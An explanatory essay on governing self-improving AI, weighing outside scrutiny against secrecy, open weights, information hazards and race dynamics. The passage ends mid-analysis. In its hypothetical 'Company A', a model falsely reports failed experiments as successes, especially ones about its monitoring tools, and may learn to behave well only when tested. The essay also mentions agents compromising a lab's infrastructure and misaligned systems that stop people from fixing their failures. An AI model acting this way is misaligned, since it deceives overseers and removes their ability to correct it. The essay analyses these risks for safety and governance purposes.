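# Open Scrutiny and Secrecy in the Governance of Self-Improving AI

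## Why free scrutiny conflicts with a bar on early self-improvement

The few companies that build the world's most capable AI systems now use those systems to help build the next ones. Many people want outsiders to be free to look for flaws in powerful AI systems, and also want no company to let a system start improving itself until someone has shown that this is safe. These demands conflict because some of the knowledge a critic needs to find a flaw would also help a competitor build a similar system sooner.

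A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model with capabilities at or near the highest at the time. Its weights are the learned numbers that make up the trained model. If the developer publishes the weights, the model is called an open-weight model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can then run it, so the developer cannot take it back.

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do some or all of the work of AI researchers and engineers. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026), the report of a July 2025 expert workshop, divides that work into engineering, such as writing code and keeping experiments running, and science, such as forming hypotheses and choosing which ideas to pursue. AI systems have so far helped most with the engineering. In the extreme case, recursive self-improvement, an AI system designs and builds its own more capable successor, which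 then does the same.

Most of this happens out of public view, during internal deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) uses that term for making an AI system available for use only inside the organisation that developed it.

### From Good's argument to the company statements of 2026

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the mathematician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good wrote that human survival depended on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. But in a passage that Gizmodo reprinted, he also wrote that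 it would be the last invention people need make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

The argument gives a reason to think the loop could start, but it doesn't establish how fast the loop would run. It also needs the premise that each generation gains enough ability to make the next step at least as easy as the last. If improvements get harder to find faster than the designers get better at finding them, the process slows to a stop.

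Later writers, including Vernor Vinge (1993) and Ray Kurzweil (2005), popularised the idea as the "technological singularity". *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, traces this line of thought back to Good and describes an institute whose purpose was to reduce the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

AI companies took up self-improvement in their own publications once their models began to do research. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) raised the question of whether the whole field should slow down as it neared systems capable of recursive self-improvement. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that an AI model would fully train its own successor by the end of 2028 at 60% or more, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). A month later, Anthropic's *When AI builds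 itself* reported internal measurements of faster work but said that full self-improvement had not arrived and was not inevitable. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI added that it did not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

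By late November the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was crediting recursive self-improvement for the laboratory's recent gains, Faridi (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement For Latest AI Capability*. Faridi uses the term for any technique by which AI systems help improve later versions of themselves. That is automated AI research, which is well under way but falls short of the closed loop that Good described.

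### The case for free scrutiny

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, describes AI in *An Alien Mind* as "grown more than designed". Pachocki means that developers repeat a simple optimisation step with an enormous amount of computing power and get a system whose overall behaviour they cannot fully describe. Large training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people who run them. Finding flaws in such a system means searching through its behaviour, and the search goes better when more people try different things.

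AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* makes the strongest case for open scrutiny. It predicts that, by default, a few dozen people inside one company would have to work out whether the world's most powerful AI system was trustworthy. A similarly small group of company leaders and government officials would decide which concerns to take seriously. These people would be in a hurry and would have a stake in the answer. The essay estimates that letting outsiders study the models and criticise the safety case (the structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use) would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem. That range is a guess, and the essay gives no example of outsiders catching a flaw that a developer had missed. The point about bias holds whatever the true number is, because hiring more people at the same company would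 not remove the bias.

The scrutiny also has to be free, meaning that a critic does not depend on the company's goodwill. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined the internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026 with the companies' cooperation. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledges that METR needs good working relationships with the companies and that it sometimes held back unflattering claims that were neither firmly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions.

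### The case for the bar

Developers can fix most software flaws later, but people who want a bar on early self-improvement think a flaw in a self-improving system might be impossible to correct. If a model has a slight tendency that its developers did not intend, and it prepares its successor's training data and writes the tests the successor must pass, it can pass on both the tendency and a test that fails to detect it. Anthropic says the rare misalignment in present models (behaviour at odds with their developers' intentions) could become more frequent and less understood with each generation until people lose control.

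Toner and colleagues identify two ways automation makes this more likely. People would review less of the research, because AI systems would produce more than anyone could read, and they would have less time to react to what they noticed. AI Futures Project adds that some failures lead a system to stop people from noticing or fixing them. One such failure could be enough if the system is more capable than its overseers and already has wide permissions. This is the reason for asking for proof beforehand. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose the strictest version, an international agreement that would halt dangerous AI research until it could go on without catastrophic risk.

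There are serious objections. The workshop behind *When AI Builds AI* split between participants who expected rapid, compounding progress and sceptics who expected an early plateau. The sceptics could point to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing which implies that a process sped up only in parts is still limited by its slow parts. If choosing good research questions remains human work, people stay involved and can correct mistakes as they go. Toner and colleagues found that new data might not settle the dispute, because each side could readily explain evidence that seemed to favour the other. But participants broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion was possible and worth preparing for.

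A different objection is that delay also has drawbacks. Pachocki argues that advances in safety have usually come together with advances in capability, and that defenders will need powerful AI against attackers who have it. He still concludes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

The bar can require secrecy because one company's restraint does not bind others, so every organisation that learns how to build such a system must also hold back. But the bar also requires some openness, because a company that examines its own system and declares it safe has not shown anyone else that it is.

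### A hypothetical company

Company A has trained a new model but has not released it. Its researchers use the model every day to write most of their code, run experiments overnight and suggest what to try next. Improvements that used to take a year now take six months. The model has also helped the company find a training method that gets the same performance from a quarter of the computing power.

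Tests show that Company A's model sometimes reports that a failed experiment succeeded, and that it does this more often when the experiment concerns the tools that monitor the model. Company A retrains the model, and the tests no longer detect the problem. The company now plans to let the model do most of the work on its successor. Company B, a rival, is eight months behind.

An outside critic would want to know whether retraining removed the problem or taught the model to behave well when tested. To find out, the critic would need the records of the original failures and a description of the fix. It would also help to question the model directly and read the reasoning it writes before answering. The critic would ask how much of the research the model does and who checks it. The critic would also want to know how the model was trained, especially what the training rewarded, because a reward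 for completed experiments could have caused the false reports.

Company B would get little from the failure records, except perhaps a warning against the same mistake. It would learn from the figures on the model's research work that the approach works and deserves more money. The training method could save it months. The reasoning text is an awkward case because it is some of the best evidence of what a model is doing and also good material for training an imitation (distillation). Pachocki writes that OpenAI hid this text from users of its first reasoning model mainly to avoid pressure on the model to make the text look good, and secondarily to prevent distillation.

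Secrecy has already limited scrutiny in a similar case. Anthropic commissioned METR to assess how far AI had accelerated the company's research. According to *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), METR reported that Anthropic had redacted the most useful evidence on the grounds that it might help other companies develop similar techniques. Readers of METR's estimate therefore cannot check the evidence it relied on most.

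Salvaggio is somewhat suspicious of the stated reason and points out that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. The company's video for investors points to a second motive for the secrecy. In the transcript that Willison (2026) published, an Anthropic co-founder describes discoveries that cut the computing power needed to train a model as a competitive advantage that is hard to replicate, and expects Claude, the company's model, to find more of them entirely on its own. Outsiders cannot tell from a redaction whether it keeps a dangerous technique from spreading or protects profits.

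### What a company can keep secret

The choice is easier if secrecy is considered separately for each kind of information. Company A holds at least six kinds, which differ in how much they would help critics and how much they would help rivals.

| Kind of information | Use to an outside critic | Use to a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Research methods | Tracing a flaw to its cause | Most of the recipe |
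| Weights | Studying and altering the model without restriction | The finished model |
| Test results | Judging whether the safeguards match the model's abilities | Knowing what is possible |
| Known flaws | Checking the fix and looking for related flaws | Little, though an attacker could exploit them |
| Progress towards self-improvement | Telling how near the company is to the bar | A reason to hurry, with few details of how |
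| Rules of oversight | Seeing who can stop the work, and on what grounds | Almost nothing |

A company can keep its weights secret and still publish its rules of oversight. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier drawn a similar distinction between kinds of openness. AI Futures Project favours letting the public know what the latest systems can do, and letting scientists study them and challenge the safety case, while keeping the weights from terrorists. The essay's author used to think that openness would feed a race between developers, but now believes that, with or without it, rivals will race about as hard as they can and the Chinese government will find out what is going on. The second reason is weaker for a rival company, which has no intelligence service.

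Others separate what should be public from what should be secret in roughly the same way. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* asks developers to publish how they decide to build larger models and to disclose dangerous capabilities, and accepts that transparency sometimes reduces security. OpenAI wants the law to require companies to track their progress towards self-improvement publicly, but also intends to protect proprietary information. Few dispute, then, that the rules of oversight can be open and that the weights of the most dangerous models should stay closed. It is harder to decide whether to publish test results and known flaws. Research methods are the hardest case because critics and rivals want the same documents.

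Publishing one kind of information can also reveal another. If Company A reports that its research doubled in speed the month after it changed how it rewards the model, it has disclosed most of a method along with the progress figure.

### Why release is the wrong line to watch

Much of the effort to make AI safe has gone into testing models before customers or the public can use them. METR points out that this approach suits products such as cars and toys, which mainly endanger the people who buy them. A powerful AI model can do harm before then. Thieves can steal the weights as soon as they exist, employees can misuse the model in secret, and the model itself can pursue unintended goals while researchers are using or even training it.

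Suppose Company A finishes training a model in January, gives it to its researchers in February, sets it to work on a successor in April and releases it in September. A law that forbids release without a safety test would not apply until September, when the successor may already be training a model of its own. Company A could also comply by never releasing anything. Stix and colleagues expect companies to move in that direction, because a model that automates the work of AI researchers may be worth more in private use than on sale. They think some advanced systems may never be used outside the companies that made them. A strict rule on release would, on its own, add to that incentive and deprive outside critics of the only version of the model they can normally test.

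In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its own research infrastructure. According to OpenAI, it temporarily shut down a service used for training and, for two weeks, paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for deployment. A test at release would have come too late to prevent any of this.

OpenAI wrote in 2025 that no one should "deploy" superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them robustly. If "deploy" means only public release, a company could run such a system internally and still comply with the principle as worded. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union and found that in most of them "deploy" could be read to cover more than public release.

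The start of self-improvement, however, is much harder to date than a release. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 working days of AI agents' effort for every working day of human labour. People still set the research priorities, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. There is no agreed figure at which a company has begun recursive self-improvement. Toner and colleagues suggest following signs such as how often people correct the AI's work, how much computing power goes to experiments that AI systems designed, and how far the best internal model is ahead of the best public one.

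All of these signs are inside the company. Toner and colleagues warn that research could accelerate enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems began operating in the outside world. Anthropic, which would pause only if it could verify that others had paused too, notes that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos.

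## Which AI research to publish and which to withhold

A company that keeps a training run secret still has to decide whether to publish what its researchers learn from it. Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" for the risk that spreading true information will do harm. For example, Company A's cheaper training method hurts nobody by itself, but publishing it could let Company B build self-improving AI months earlier, before anyone knows how to do so safely.

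### Which kinds of openness help

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) examines the short-term and long-term effects of each kind of openness. Bostrom thought almost any increase in openness was desirable in the near term, because it spreads useful techniques at little cost. Whether openness is desirable in the long term depends on how it affects two problems: getting very advanced AI to do what its designers intend (the control problem), and getting whoever controls such AI to use it for the common good.

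Releasing source code lets more people use current techniques almost for free. Bostrom expected only a small gain from this, since so much code was already public. The effect over several years is harder to predict, because a firm that cannot profit from its ideas has less reason to pay for research. Firms would still have some incentive, since rivals need time to copy even a free idea and talented researchers prefer employers who let them publish. Bostrom guessed that a laboratory choosing to be more open would speed up progress, but that a rule forcing every laboratory to be open could speed it up or slow it down.

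In the long term, open code makes the race between developers closer. If they all have the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them. Bostrom imagines a developer that has finished a system but needs six more months to build and test a way to control it. A developer with a year's lead can take the six months, but one with a two-month lead would fall behind a less careful rival. The same problem arises if a safe system runs much more slowly than an unsafe one. The more competitors there are near the front, the more likely at least one will go ahead without safeguards.

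Bostrom also gives a simple model of how openness helps small groups. Suppose that building advanced AI takes ten key ideas, and that a small group has a 50% chance of finding any one of them in the time available. A group a little over three times as large would have a 90% chance. If everyone works in secret, each group must find all ten ideas itself, which the small group has about a 0.1% chance of doing and the large group about a 35% chance. If nine of the ideas are public, the chances rise to 50% and 90%. The percentages are invented, but the formula is Bostrom's. Publication therefore increases the number of groups that a bar on early self-improvement would have to restrain.

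Open publication also makes a small group less likely to keep the gains from advanced AI for itself. Some people hope that many AI systems would keep one another in check. Bostrom doubts this, partly because systems built from the same public code might share the same flaw.

Bostrom treats scientific ideas much like source code. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, distinguishes between them, arguing that papers and data are more important to research than code and less dangerous. A working system is hard to rebuild from a paper because so much depends on settings that the paper leaves out. This argument is weaker now than it was in 2016, because filling in the missing settings by trial and error is the kind of well-defined task that OpenAI says its automated research intern can do.

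Bostrom discusses data only in a note. He thinks it resembles science and code, except that it can raise privacy problems. Many data sets are useful for one application but do little for AI research in general. This is less true of a frontier model's reasoning text, which is useful for distillation.

Safety techniques are the easiest case. Bostrom calls openness about them unambiguously good as long as it does not reveal too much else. Outsiders should be especially useful here because developers can fool themselves about safety more easily than about capability. Developers soon notice if a model can't write working code, but they may never get such clear feedback about a hidden safety flaw. Outsiders may also care more about safety for its own sake because they have less to gain from a faster system.

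Openness about capabilities has mixed effects. It helps the public and governments prepare, and shows governments when they might need to step in. It can also make competitors hurry, as it does in a formal model of AI competition that Bostrom helped write. Bostrom is more favourable to openness about goals, plans and governance. Projects with widely attractive goals would gain support, and rivals who expected to share in a project's success would have less reason to cut corners to beat it. However, a company can publish goals it does not intend to keep.

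Publishing methods decades before advanced AI arrives does little harm, because they would have spread by then anyway. A developer could publish its research early on and become more secretive later. But if it can stop publishing whenever it likes, its early openness doesn't guarantee that it will eventually share the benefits.

Much of the dispute over how fast to develop advanced AI is about whose interests count. Almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, so people who care mainly about those alive now have a strong reason to want the benefits soon. If future generations count equally, avoiding a catastrophe matters far more than getting those benefits a few years earlier. Bostrom expects openness to affect speed only modestly, and gives more weight to its effect on how close the race between AI developers is.

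### Testing each finding

Sorting research by kind treats all safety techniques alike and all algorithms alike, although some are much more dangerous than others. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) propose judging each finding by whether publishing it would do more to help people misuse it than to help people prevent misuse.

Whether to publish a finding depends on what attackers and defenders would know if it were withheld. If attackers are about to discover it themselves, withholding it protects people only briefly. The decision also depends on whether attackers have the skill and resources to use what they read. For defenders, the most important factors are whether a good defence exists and how easily it can reach everyone who needs it.

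AI researchers have taken many of their ideas about disclosure from computer security, where publication often favours defenders because a software company can write one fix and send it to every customer. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against assuming that AI works the same way, and compare it with other fields. In 2003 the computer scientist Matt Blaze published a way to turn the key to one door into a master key for the whole building. Fixing the flaw meant replacing the locks one door at a time. Publishing how to make a pathogen or a nuclear weapon is more dangerous still, because the defences are slow, incomplete or missing.

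An invented example shows how much the fix matters. Suppose a researcher finds a flaw that lets criminals take over AI agents that many companies use. One criminal group already knows the flaw and attacks 20 companies a month. If the researcher publishes, nine more groups will learn it and attacks will rise to 200 a month. If the researcher keeps quiet, the developer will not find the flaw for two years.

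If the researcher stays silent, there will be 480 attacks over the two years. Suppose, though, that the developer can fix the flaw within a month of publication and that 98% of companies install the fix. Publishing would then lead to 200 attacks in the first month and 4 in each of the following 23 months, or 292 in total, so the researcher should publish.

Now suppose the flaw is in an open-weight model and nobody can fix the copies already in use. Publication then leads to 200 attacks every month, or 4,800 over two years, so the researcher should withhold the finding.

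| | Attacks if the flaw is fixable | Attacks if it is not |
|---|---:|---:|
| Researcher keeps quiet | 480 | 480 |
| Researcher publishes | 292 | 4,800 |

Both answers could easily change. If more than about 6% of companies failed to install the fix, publishing the fixable flaw would cause more attacks than withholding it. If all ten groups already knew the unfixable flaw, withholding it would prevent no attacks, while publishing it would at least warn companies to stop using the model. The researcher could also report the fixable flaw privately and publish after the developer had fixed it, which would avoid most of the attacks in the first month.

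The test is harder to apply to a method of self-improvement. The people who might misuse it include respectable companies that believe they are being careful, and the harm might be a single catastrophe that no one can quantify in advance. A fix would be a reliable way to control the resulting system, and nobody has one, so the method looks more like the unfixable flaw. But the leading companies may already know the method, in which case publishing it mainly helps less advanced developers and outside researchers who want to study the danger.

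### Kantrowitz's case for openness

The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz thought that calculations of this sort leave out how secrecy affects the people who keep the secrets. *The Weapon of Openness* (Kantrowitz, 1989) is about military technology in peacetime, but its argument fits an AI company fairly well. Technical progress depends on finding errors. People correct ordinary errors without much trouble, but they find it much harder to correct "cherished" errors, which powerful people protect because their money or prestige depends on them.

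In open science, a critic can attack a cherished error in a journal or at a meeting, but in a secret project the critic has to win a political fight against people of higher rank. At Company A, the belief that retraining stopped the false reports could easily become such an error, because the company's plans for the successor depend on it and the only people who can challenge it work for the managers who made those plans.

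Kantrowitz also argued that secrecy corrupts an organisation gradually, as people learn to use it to hide waste and get ahead. This explains why secrecy can work well in an emergency. The scientists who joined secret projects in the Second World War had learned their habits in open science, and the war ended before they lost them.

Kantrowitz accepted some secrecy. The United States was then developing a missile defence that an enemy might defeat with decoys. He would have kept the decoy designs secret but paid for separate, unclassified research into how well decoys could work in general. The public could then judge whether the defence was worth building. An AI equivalent would be academic research on how self-improving systems fail, using small models and no company secrets.

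The essay gives little evidence for gradual decay. Technology companies develop products in secret for decades without obviously getting worse at it, and some secret agencies have stayed ahead of open science for a long time. IBM and the US National Security Agency (NSA) knew about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking ciphers, about fifteen years before academics published it.

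A better reply accepts Kantrowitz's account of how research works. He valued openness because it makes technology advance faster, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to delay AI self-improvement. The point about cherished errors still holds, but it supports opening a company's safety claims to critics more than it supports publishing its methods.

### MIRI's case for withholding

In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that had worked for years on the dangers of an intelligence explosion, stopped publishing most of its research. MIRI's *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018) called the new policy "nondisclosed-by-default". Staff would keep results internal unless they decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

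MIRI withheld research partly because any deep insight might help someone build more capable AI, but it also gave practical reasons. Its researchers were trying to clear up basic confusions about how to aim a powerful AI system at a goal, and they thought few outsiders would benefit from half-finished ideas. Writing for outsiders also took time. Concern about helping others build more capable AI had also kept researchers from exploring whole areas of thought. When MIRI set up closed retreats, where everyone knew the ideas would stay private, people reported that they could think more freely because they could leave worrying about an idea's dangers until after they had it.

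Withholding a result also lets a laboratory publish it later, whereas publication can't be undone. MIRI expected it might take years to see where an insight led, so it was prepared for very long delays.

MIRI itself listed the drawbacks of withholding its research. Recruiting and fundraising would be harder, the latter because donors could see less of its work. It would get fewer useful comments from outside, and other researchers could not build on its results. Kantrowitz would add that an institute that hides its research cannot easily learn that the research is making no progress.

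Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) reported that Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, cautiously welcomed the group's move to secrecy. He thought it useful because others would be able to see how it turned out. OpenAI's charter already predicted that safety and security concerns would lead OpenAI to publish less.

In late 2020 MIRI announced that the research it had begun in secret had largely failed, and *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* described a shift towards policy and public outreach. Research of this kind usually fails, so it would be unfair to blame the secrecy. But outsiders never saw the details, so they cannot tell whether a critic could have spotted the trouble sooner, and the experiment produced much less of the evidence that Clark hoped for.

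### Safety findings that also improve capabilities

Bostrom's easiest case, openness about safety techniques, depends on separating safety from capability. MIRI used two examples from mathematics to explain why this may be impossible. Interval arithmetic tracks the largest possible error in a calculation. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so a safety finding of that kind would be fine to publish. Probability theory can't sort photographs of cats by itself, but it was central to the discovery of the machine learning methods that can. Someone who had just worked out the basic rules of probability could not have known whether they would lead to new capabilities.

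Researchers who were worried about safety helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. The method made models more likely to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. It also turned them into popular products, and the revenue helped pay for the next generation of models.

Self-improvement worsens the overlap between safety and capabilities research. If Company A's model reports failed experiments as successes, the company cannot hand it more research. A reliable way to catch false reports would be a safety technique, but it would also remove the main obstacle to automating the company's research. If Company A publishes the technique, Company B can automate its research as well.

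Withholding every such finding would be a mistake, because Company B may automate its research anyway and would then lack the means to catch false reports. MIRI accepted a version of this point. It thought publishing its insights was less risky if advanced AI was close, because others would have little time to turn them into new capabilities. AI systems now do much of the research at leading companies, which is a reason to publish more safety work than MIRI did in 2018. That reason is weaker for techniques whose first effect would be to let a company remove people from its research.

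### Three earlier attempts to hold back research

In early 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues in the United States and France not to publish experiments on whether splitting uranium atoms released extra neutrons, which might make a chain reaction and perhaps a bomb possible. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published anyway, and Szilard's American colleagues then did too. Within days of the French team's April paper, German physicists were telling their government that nuclear explosives might be possible.

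Szilard had more success in 1940, after war had begun in Europe. Enrico Fermi agreed to withhold a measurement showing that pure graphite could be used in a reactor. German physicists tested impure graphite, got a discouraging result and relied on scarce heavy water, though their project had other troubles too. American journals also began sending papers on uranium to a committee of scientists before printing them. When Glenn Seaborg's group discovered plutonium that December, it sent two letters to the *Physical Review*, but Bernstein notes in *Secrets* that the details did not appear until after the war.

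In 1942, however, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on fission, guessed the reason, and wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet bomb project. An AI laboratory that suddenly stopped publishing on one subject could alert its rivals in the same way.

In the late 1970s, when cryptographers had no war to unite them, the NSA became alarmed that university researchers were publishing work on codes. According to Kantrowitz, the agency's director, Bobby Inman, objected that open research might show other countries that their codes were weak, and might produce codes that even the NSA could not break. In 1981 a study group of academics and officials recommended a voluntary system in which researchers would send papers to the NSA before publication and the agency could request but not require changes.

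Some researchers submitted their papers for voluntary review and others ignored the system, which had lost most of its importance by the end of the decade. In 1989, at the NSA's request, Xerox held back a paper on new ciphers by its employee Ralph Merkle, but the activist John Gilmore obtained a copy and posted it online. Open cryptography went on to protect online banking and shopping, so few people now regret that voluntary review failed. Kantrowitz inferred from Inman's worry that if a few mathematicians working in the open could find things that foreign governments' secret agencies would miss, the NSA was probably missing things too.

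The most recent of these disputes concerned bird flu. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's group in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group in the United States each altered H5N1 influenza so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. That December a US government advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to publish the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work. The journals delayed publication while officials looked for a workable way to give the full text only to scientists and health agencies who needed it, but the officials found none. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions and supported full publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers appeared within a few months.

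Flu researchers also paused such experiments for about a year, which was easier than deciding who could read the results. The board had stepped in only after the work was done and several people knew how to do it. Bostrom mentions the wider debate over these experiments, between flu researchers and epidemiologists from a neighbouring field, as a possible example of outsiders seeing risks more clearly.

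AI companies are in a worse position to withhold research than the physicists of 1940, who were few, knew one another and mostly feared the same enemy. The companies compete for money and staff, and some are in rival countries. They have one advantage over the university cryptographers in that much of their work depends on expensive computers, so an outsider who reads a withheld method may still be unable to use it.

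### Self-improvement methods in the open

Academic researchers now publish methods of self-improvement as ordinary computer science. In April 2026 the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main AI research conferences, held a workshop on recursive self-improvement in Rio de Janeiro. According to ICLR (2026), the workshop aimed to "surface the methods that work". Its organisers came from universities and from companies including ByteDance, Tencent and Meta, and Tencent and Meta also sponsored it (ICLR, 2026).

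One of the six themes on the workshop's website covered alignment, security and safety. The shorter official announcement mentioned governing self-improving systems, but safety was not among its five themes. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, called it unconscionable to treat the subject like an obscure problem in mathematics. Mingchen Zhuge, one of the organisers, replied that the field was at an early stage and that work on safety would be very welcome.

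ICLR's *Accepted Papers* (2026) lists 110 papers, and only a handful have titles about safety. One studies reward hacking in self-improving coding agents, which happens when a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. Most of the other papers have little to do with an AI system that builds its successor, and instead cover topics such as robots that practise a task or programs that correct their own charts. The workshop's definition of "self-improvement" is broad enough to include a model checking its answer and trying again.

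A few papers come closer to the self-improvement that worries people. One studies how to automate AI research by running the experiments that a model proposes. Another, listed in ICLR's *Oral Session II* (2026), tests whether AI agents can automate post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. Such a test helps outsiders judge how close companies are to automating AI research, and also gives developers a score to improve.

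On Shevlane and Dafoe's test, the case for withholding most of these papers is weak. The leading companies have more computing power and probably know more than the authors do, so publication gives them little. Openness also exposes weak claims. One accepted paper reports that simple methods compete well with the more elaborate approach of evolving programs, which helps in judging how fast self-improvement might go. The case for withholding would be stronger if a university group found a method that the companies lacked and that needed little computing power. The workshop's published themes don't suggest that its reviewers would have treated such a paper differently.

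### The July 2026 argument over open weights

Publishing a model's weights gives others a finished model rather than just the ideas they would get from a paper. In July 2026 the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 roughly matched the best closed models. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* describes the open letters and essays that followed, as technology companies tried to influence the US government's response.

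The letter "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", dated 24 July, was signed by 235 companies, including Nvidia and Amazon, and later by OpenAI. In the main argument, quoted by Willison (2026) in *Open letters about AI development*, the signatories say that closed models can be stolen and can fail in ways that outsiders cannot see. If everyone depends on a few such models, they argue, one failure can affect everyone. They say open weights let many researchers look for faults and develop safeguards. They also defend distillation as a normal technique.

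Three days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that criminals could use powerful models for cyber or biological attacks and that authoritarian governments might overtake the United States. He wanted mandatory safety tests, tighter controls on advanced chips and action against large-scale distillation, but said Anthropic had never called for a ban on open weights. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta took the opposing view on 28 July, arguing that wide access would stop a few companies and governments from controlling the future.

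Each side was also defending its business, since Nvidia sells the chips on which people run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Their arguments should still be judged on their merits. The open letter is right that having the weights allows much deeper study than typing questions into a company's website. A researcher can examine the calculations inside the model, retrain it, and repeat an old experiment without worrying that the company has since changed the model.

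However, this scrutiny is most useful if someone can act on the findings. If researchers discover a serious fault in an open model, the developer can publish a better version and responsible users will switch to it, but people who want to exploit the fault can keep the old one. Open weights help outsiders find flaws but make it harder for the developer to fix them. This tradeoff is worthwhile for a model that can do little harm, but not for one that could automate AI research.

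Keeping weights closed doesn't fully contain a model, because a rival can buy access and train its own model on the output, a method called distillation. The company selling access can still limit how much each customer uses and close suspicious accounts, but it has no such controls over weights that others have downloaded.

### Why nobody can recall released weights

Someone who downloads a model's weights can copy them and run the model on a computer with no connection to the developer. The developer can delete its own copy and ask websites to delete theirs, but it doesn't know where all the other copies are. A licence can forbid dangerous uses, and a court may enforce it against a known company, but it will do little to stop an anonymous user or one in another country.

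Users can also remove an open model's safeguards. A closed model runs on the developer's machines, so the developer can block dangerous requests, watch for misuse and add protections later. With an open model, the user can turn off any separate filter and use further training to remove the model's trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

A stopping rule is a developer's promise to halt if its model shows certain abilities. Suppose a company releases a model's weights in March after its tests find that the model cannot do AI research unaided. In June, someone gives the model better tools, and it becomes able to do that research. If the weights were still private, the company could stop using the model and cut off its customers. After release, it can stop only its own work, and anyone with a copy can decide whether to use the model to develop a successor.

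Future of Life Institute's *Should AI be open* made the same point with an imaginary Dr Good, who discovers how to build superintelligent AI but waits until it is safe. If Dr Good has put the plans online, Dr Amoral can build it at once, so the most careless person with access determines when it gets built. Krakovna warned in 2016 that a released system would also be difficult to shut down or to stop from copying itself across the internet.

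Dr Amoral needs a very large computer. Running a frontier model is expensive, and training a better one costs far more, so most people who download the weights could not use them to start recursive self-improvement. Limits on computing power might still restrain the few who could. But that protection weakens as computing gets cheaper and as researchers publish ways to train models with less computing power.

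A developer that wants to release a model's weights eventually can wait until it has tested the model for longer and others have had time to prepare. It loses little by waiting if it later decides to release the weights, and it can still decide not to. But waiting protects the world only while every other developer with a model of similar ability waits too.

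## How knowing a rival's progress changes the race

Bostrom pointed out that a developer with a long lead can delay for safety and still stay ahead, while one with a close rival may not be able to. But a developer has to act on what it believes about its rivals, so news of a company's progress can make a race safer or more dangerous even if it doesn't help anyone build a better model.

### A model of the race

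*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. The team then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow the team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds its AI first.

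After that, only the winner's safety matters. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is the team's enmity towards the rival. When e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins as long as the AI is safe, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

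Capability and safety are on the same scale, so dropping all precautions helps a team as much as one extra unit of capability. When μ is large, capability usually decides the race and reducing precautions achieves little, but when μ is small, reducing precautions can decide it. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing its own choice alone.

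### Two teams that know each other's capability

Suppose the leader is ahead in capability by d and chooses safety s. To overtake, its rival must cut its own safety to just below s − d. The rival would then win, and could expect a value of about s − d. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e)s, because the leader's AI works with probability s and the rival values that outcome at 1 − e. Overtaking is worthwhile if

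s − d > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > d/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the rival to overtake, so in the paper's formula it sets its safety level, s, at d/e, with a maximum of 1. The rival keeps its own safety at s − d, so the leader would lose if it took any more care.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. The rival could win by cutting its safety to just under 0.2, but winning that way would be worth about 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is worth the same (0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2), so the rival has no reason to overtake.

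The chance of disaster for other leads and enmities is as follows.

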